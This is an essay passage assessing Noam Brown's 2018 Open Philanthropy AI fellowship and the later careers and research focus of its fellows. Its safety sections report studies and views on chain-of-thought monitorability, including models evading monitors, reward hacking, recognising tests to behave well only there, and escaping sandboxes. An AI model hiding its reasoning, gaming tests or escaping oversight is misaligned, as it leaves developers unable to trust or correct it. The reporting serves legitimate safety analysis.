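Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes of this decline in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that unwritten reasoning improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, could instead increase a model's control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues called their two measures imperfect, but concluded that chains of thought would become harder to monitor as models became more intelligent.

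On this evidence, reasoning research is only partly responsible. Even without o1, developers would have kept improving pretraining, and their models would have become better at unwritten reasoning. But reinforcement learning is central to reasoning models, and it can make their written reasoning less trustworthy. The LessWrong writer draganover collected further evidence for the link with pretraining in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), and urged all the leading companies to publish their figures.

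The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. However, these were experimental models, and a chain of thought can be informative about what a model will do without explaining why.

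### Brown's own views on safety

Brown has contributed publicly to this debate mostly through talks and interviews. He did not co-author the paper by Korbak and colleagues or the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, and his main published research is on games and reasoning. His remarks are evidence of what he believes, but they should not count as safety research.

His concern seems to have grown. In an interview published as *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* by The Transcript Desk, Brown recalled being asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in a public Reddit question-and-answer session at the end of 2017, a few months before the fellowship award. Asked whether it concerned him, he remembered replying that he was "not super worried" and was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years.

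By April 2025 he was taking the risks more seriously. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (2025), a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Brown presented slides by Stephen McAleer, who could not attend, and pointed out where he disagreed. McAleer argued that large-scale reinforcement learning produces goal-driven agents that are much harder to align than earlier models. Brown agreed that greater capability makes alignment harder, but he thought that stronger agents amplify known problems, such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted), rather than create a fundamentally different one.

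They also disagreed about monitoring. McAleer expected strong models to outsmart any weaker models watching them. Brown called the worry valid but thought weaker monitors could still work, because spotting bad behaviour is easier than carrying out the task. AISI's sandbox results are consistent with both views, since the monitor caught most of the complicated escapes but missed many of the simpler ones.

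Brown and McAleer agreed that developers could not rely on a small amount of alignment training at the end. A model might learn to recognise the situations used in that training, behave well in them, and behave as before elsewhere. McAleer proposed doing alignment work throughout reinforcement learning instead. One version would train a detector of cheating against a second model that tries to fool it, a two-player contest of the kind Brown had studied for years in poker. Brown pointed out that this training needs cases where developers already know whether the model cheated, and that the detector might be unreliable in cases where they don't know.

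By September 2026 several of these worries had become practical problems. In Xu's report of the interview with Patel, Brown said that models could now recognise some tests. If researchers give a model a mathematics problem and leave the answer in a nearby folder, it may avoid looking because it has identified the folder as a trap. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test. Xu's translation sometimes attributes Brown's answers to Patel, so it is a better guide to Brown's general position than to his exact words.

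Brown also told Patel that chains of thought were becoming less trustworthy. He considered readable reasoning close to the best case for safety, but warned that whenever developers change a model's training because of something they read in its reasoning, they put some pressure on the model to hide it. He thought monitoring and sandboxes could buy time but not replace alignment. In the interview, he also blamed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents on misaligned models, not on the use of many agents, and concluded, "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI."

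These problems matter most if AI systems take over building better AI systems. Brown thought the time needed to train models and run experiments would keep this from making research a hundred times faster overnight, but he considered even a threefold increase enormous, given how quickly the field was already moving. He also worried about the time available for testing. Companies were releasing new models about every two months, so if a model could work on a task for three months, nobody could observe it doing so before the next release. Brown expected companies to keep their best systems internal for longer, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what the most capable models could do.

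Brown wanted a model's rate of cheating or scheming in tests to be at or near zero before the model helps to build its successor. He did not think 1% was good enough; in a group of 10,000 agents, that would mean about 100 misbehaving. But a low rate is reassuring only if the model cannot detect that it is being tested, and more intelligent models are better at detecting this. Brown offered no solution to this problem, and said researchers still had to work out how to measure alignment and how to know when they had achieved it.

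## Did the fellowship produce safety work or capabilities work?

The fellowship supported both safety and capabilities work, and its last class leaned much more towards safety than Brown's did. Of the 41 fellows in its five classes, about half described mainly safety research, and about one in seven, including Brown, described mainly capabilities research. These descriptions date from when the fellows won their awards, and Open Philanthropy's grant pages don't cover what the fellows did afterwards. The descriptions are therefore better evidence of whom the funder chose than of what its money produced.

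### Brown's class

The table sorts the 2018 class by what each fellow wanted to study, according to the biographies that Open Philanthropy published. Employers are a poor guide to whether someone does safety research, because AI companies also employ people to find dangerous behaviour in their models, and universities also employ people to make models faster and cheaper. "Mixed" means research aimed at both safety and capabilities, and "neither" means research that mainly aims at something else, such as understanding the human mind. The categories are a matter of judgement.

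| Fellow | Research interest in 2018 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Machine learning that is provably reliable and fair, even when someone is trying to fool it | Safety |
| Chris Maddison | Better tools for inference and optimisation, to widen the range of usable models | Capabilities |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn by themselves in uncertain surroundings, with safety guarantees | Mixed |
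| Jon Gauthier | Computational models of how people acquire and understand language | Neither |
| Michael Janner | Machines that solve problems as flexibly as humans do | Capabilities |
| Noam Brown | Strategic reasoning in imperfect-information games | Capabilities |
| Ruth Fong | Understanding, explaining and improving what neural networks represent internally | Safety |

Three of the seven had capabilities interests, so Brown was not an unusual choice for his class. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Berkenkamp could count as a safety researcher, and Gauthier hoped that studying human language would give people building language systems better goals.

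By 2020 Maddison was helping to supervise Dami Choi, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto who won the fellowship that year. Choi wanted to make the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret, a mix of capabilities and safety aims.

### The later classes

Open Philanthropy lists grants of about $8.7 million for the five classes. The next table applies the same categories to all five. Its last column counts the biographies that use the word "align" in any form, which is a cruder check but needs no judgement.

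| Class | Fellows | Grant | Safety | Mixed | Capabilities | Neither | Use "align" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | $8,710,000 | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

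The figures for 2021 are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's page lists a total of four fellows and $1 million but has biographies of five people. Good Ventures' version of Open Philanthropy's recommendation lists five fellows and $1.3 million, which would bring the total for all five classes to about $9 million.

After Brown, Aidan Gomez is the clearest example of a fellow who worked on capabilities. He co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019, the year of his award. Open Philanthropy said his research sought ways to scale single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", though it also said he took a humanist view of machine learning's risks. Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, wanted to reduce the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. Jared Quincy Davis, a 2021 fellow, hoped that advances in AI would speed up technological progress in general.

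Other fellows just as clearly worked on safety. Smitha Milli, in Gomez's class, studied how a system can learn what people want when their behaviour is not fully rational. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, was a 2020 fellow. According to Open Philanthropy, he was working out what safe AI requires, which included testing models in unforeseen situations and measuring how well they matched human values. Collin Burns, from the 2021 class, wanted to make AI trustworthy and aligned with human values.

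A fellow's stated topic can be misleading. Ethan Perez, another 2020 fellow, was developing algorithms that might one day answer questions that people cannot. This work raises a central safety problem, how to train a system when nobody can check its answers, even though it sounds like capabilities research. Perez later did safety research at Anthropic. He is listed as mixed in the table, but someone who knew only his biography could reasonably have put him under capabilities.

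Seven of the 11 biographies in the 2022 class mention alignment, compared with three of the 30 from earlier classes. This is partly because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, paid half the cost of five fellows who had also won its awards. But Open Philanthropy funded the other six alone, and three of their biographies mention alignment too. Another of the six, Adam Gleave, does not use the word but was testing whether highly capable game-playing systems could be tricked into losing. Gleave also co-founded FAR.AI, which published Brown's 2025 talk on alignment.

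The change may have come about because Open Philanthropy started to favour alignment, or because more of the strongest students took it up. The biographies are not enough to tell which, and the word "alignment" had also become more common by 2022. A larger pool of applicants does not explain the change well, because applications had already roughly doubled by 2020, from more than 180 for Brown's class to more than 380, with little effect on the kind of research the fellows described.

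Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants ends with the 2022 class. The organisation does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped naming fellows, or to have published an evaluation of the programme. Payments may have continued for years after the last class was chosen, because the 2022 grant covered five years and one fellow, Cassidy Laidlaw, put off starting until 2023.

### What would count as success?

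Catherine Olsson, who worked on technical AI grants at Open Philanthropy and was one of the two investigators for the 2020 class, corrected someone who had described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, writing that they were "mostly not." The first three classes support Olsson's statement. Even on a generous definition, safety research was the main interest of only 10 of their 25 members.

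Counting safety researchers therefore holds the fellowship to a stricter standard than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy wanted to support promising researchers, build a community among them, and leave them free to improve the outcomes of AI progress as they saw fit. It clearly achieved the first aim. The second is hard to judge from outside, since a list of fellows doesn't show what they learned from one another.

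The third aim matters most, and a head count can overstate or understate the grant's effect on it. The count includes students who had already settled on safety research, even if the grant changed nothing for them. It also misses capabilities researchers who become more careful or persuade their employers to test models better, which may do a great deal of good. Still, Olsson's remark means Open Philanthropy has to show that such benefits occurred. If the fellows were mostly not going to do safety research, the case for paying them from a budget for AI risk depends on those benefits.

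Programmes that select people for safety work offer a rough comparison. In one dataset of 647 people from nine such programmes, an estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. About a third of the people in that dataset came from MATS, a research training programme. According to figures for MATS, 80% of its alumni work in safety and 10% in capabilities.

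These numbers cannot simply be set against the six capabilities researchers among the 41 fellows, for several reasons:

- The fellows' figure describes their plans at the time of the award, while the other two describe jobs that people held later.
- The other programmes typically last a few months and take people who already want to work on AI safety. A doctorate lasts years, and the fellowship accepted students from the whole field.
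- The person who compiled the dataset produced the 4.5% estimate quickly, without a formal definition of safety work. The estimate also misses capabilities research outside the leading companies, and some of the programmes train people for policy careers.

The comparison shows that selecting for safety reduces the number of people who go into capabilities research but doesn't eliminate it. If each member of a class of seven had a 10% chance of going into capabilities research, there would still be a 52% chance that at least one of them would.

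Brown's class is also too small to give a precise estimate of how often fellows make careers in capabilities. If he were the only one of the seven to do so, that would be reasonably compatible with any underlying rate from 0.4% to 58% (the 95% confidence interval).

Counting all three fellows with capabilities interests in 2018 gives an interval of 10% to 82%, which is hardly more informative. Both calculations also treat the fellows as random draws, but Open Philanthropy chose them deliberately and may have wanted a varied group.

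### What difference did the grant make to Brown?

The grant probably made almost no difference to Brown's research. He had already built Libratus and won a major best-paper prize before Open Philanthropy chose him. According to the speaker biography for *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk he gave at Microsoft's invitation while still a student, *Science* published the Libratus research and named it one of 12 finalists for the magazine's breakthrough of the year.

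Government grants paid for much of Brown's research, Tencent gave him a second fellowship, and Facebook hired him the same year. Without Open Philanthropy, he would most likely have written much the same thesis, joined the same company and built Pluribus at about the same time.

It is harder to rule out that the fellowship influenced Brown through its community. At its gatherings, he could have met fellows working on reliability and interpretability and heard their arguments about risk. He did become more concerned about AI risk between 2017 and 2026. But during that time he also saw AI improve much faster than he expected while working at two leading AI companies, which is enough to explain the change. He does not appear to have attributed it to the fellowship.

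The introductions could also have helped capabilities research. Gauthier had spent time at OpenAI and Google Brain, where his advisers included Ilya Sutskever. Brown later praised Sutskever's early confidence in reasoning research. Maddison was working at DeepMind. There is no evidence that such contacts led Brown to OpenAI five years later, and he hardly needed them given his reputation.

A reasonable guess is that the grant had at most a one in twenty chance of changing the course of Brown's career, in either direction. The chance that it led him to think about the risks somewhat earlier is higher, but there is little evidence to base a number on.

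If this is about right, Open Philanthropy deserves little blame for Brown's part in o1 and little credit for Pluribus. A more serious objection is that the money could have done more elsewhere. An equal share of the 2018 grant would have been more than Good Ventures listed for its two technical safety students combined. Brown probably received less than an equal share, but he was likely to succeed without the money.

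### Could Open Philanthropy have seen this coming?

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of Brown's award in particular, but a critic could build a good case from Open Philanthropy's own records. The organisation was worried about advanced AI, yet it looked for people with outstanding technical ability, whom AI companies were also competing to hire, and attached no known conditions about research topics or employers. Brown's biography described his poker program as an application of wider research on strategic reasoning, so its possible uses outside games were publicly known.

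On this view, Open Philanthropy only needed to expect that some very able people working on capabilities would continue to do so with more success, not to predict reasoning models. It also could have reconsidered after the first year, but it chose Gomez, whose biography stated the aim of building much larger networks.

The best reply is that Brown, Gomez and others like them were going to do capabilities research anyway, so a stipend added very little to the speed of AI progress. Persuading even one of them to take safety seriously could matter far more, because such people go on to influence what the leading companies build. A fellowship open only to committed safety researchers would have missed them. It might also have turned away students whose interests were still developing, or whose proposals, like Perez's, did not look much like safety research.

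This reply is a convincing defence of the grant to Brown, which probably did little harm, but a less convincing defence of the programme's design. If the fellowship was too minor to push Brown towards capabilities, it was probably also too minor to move him towards safety. The benefit had to come from the community, and Open Philanthropy has published too little about it to show that it changed what fellows did. The general risk of supporting capabilities research was foreseeable, even though the route from poker to reasoning models was not.

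### Brown's advice to students

Brown now thinks the best course for a promising student is to leave university and join an AI lab immediately, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (2026). He gave this advice on a podcast released on 24 November and called it his most controversial opinion. The interview is probably the one Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* lists as *Why Game Theory Didn't Lead to General Intelligence*.

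Brown's argument is mostly about timing. He expects AI to keep advancing rapidly over the next two years, partly because AI systems will help build their successors. He thinks limited computing power and a continuing need for human experts will slow this down. If he is right, a student who begins a five-year doctorate now will still be studying when much of the important work happens. When the interviewer pointed out that Brown had not dropped out himself, he replied that he had studied before the current boom. But he had taken the Facebook job before finishing his doctorate.

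Brown also said that people he had hired who left university before completing the final year of their undergraduate degrees had performed exceptionally well. This is weak evidence for the advice, because he presumably hired them for their unusual ability. Their success does not show how students fare if they leave university and no leading lab hires them.

Brown's advice need not favour capabilities, since the labs also employ safety researchers and have the most advanced models to study. But it is nearly the opposite of the fellowship's approach of giving students money and time to decide for themselves which research was worth doing. Somebody who joins a company at 20 will have had less time to form an independent view of its plans. If many students follow the advice, it will also harm everyone else. Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as the labs draw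 students and professors out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build.
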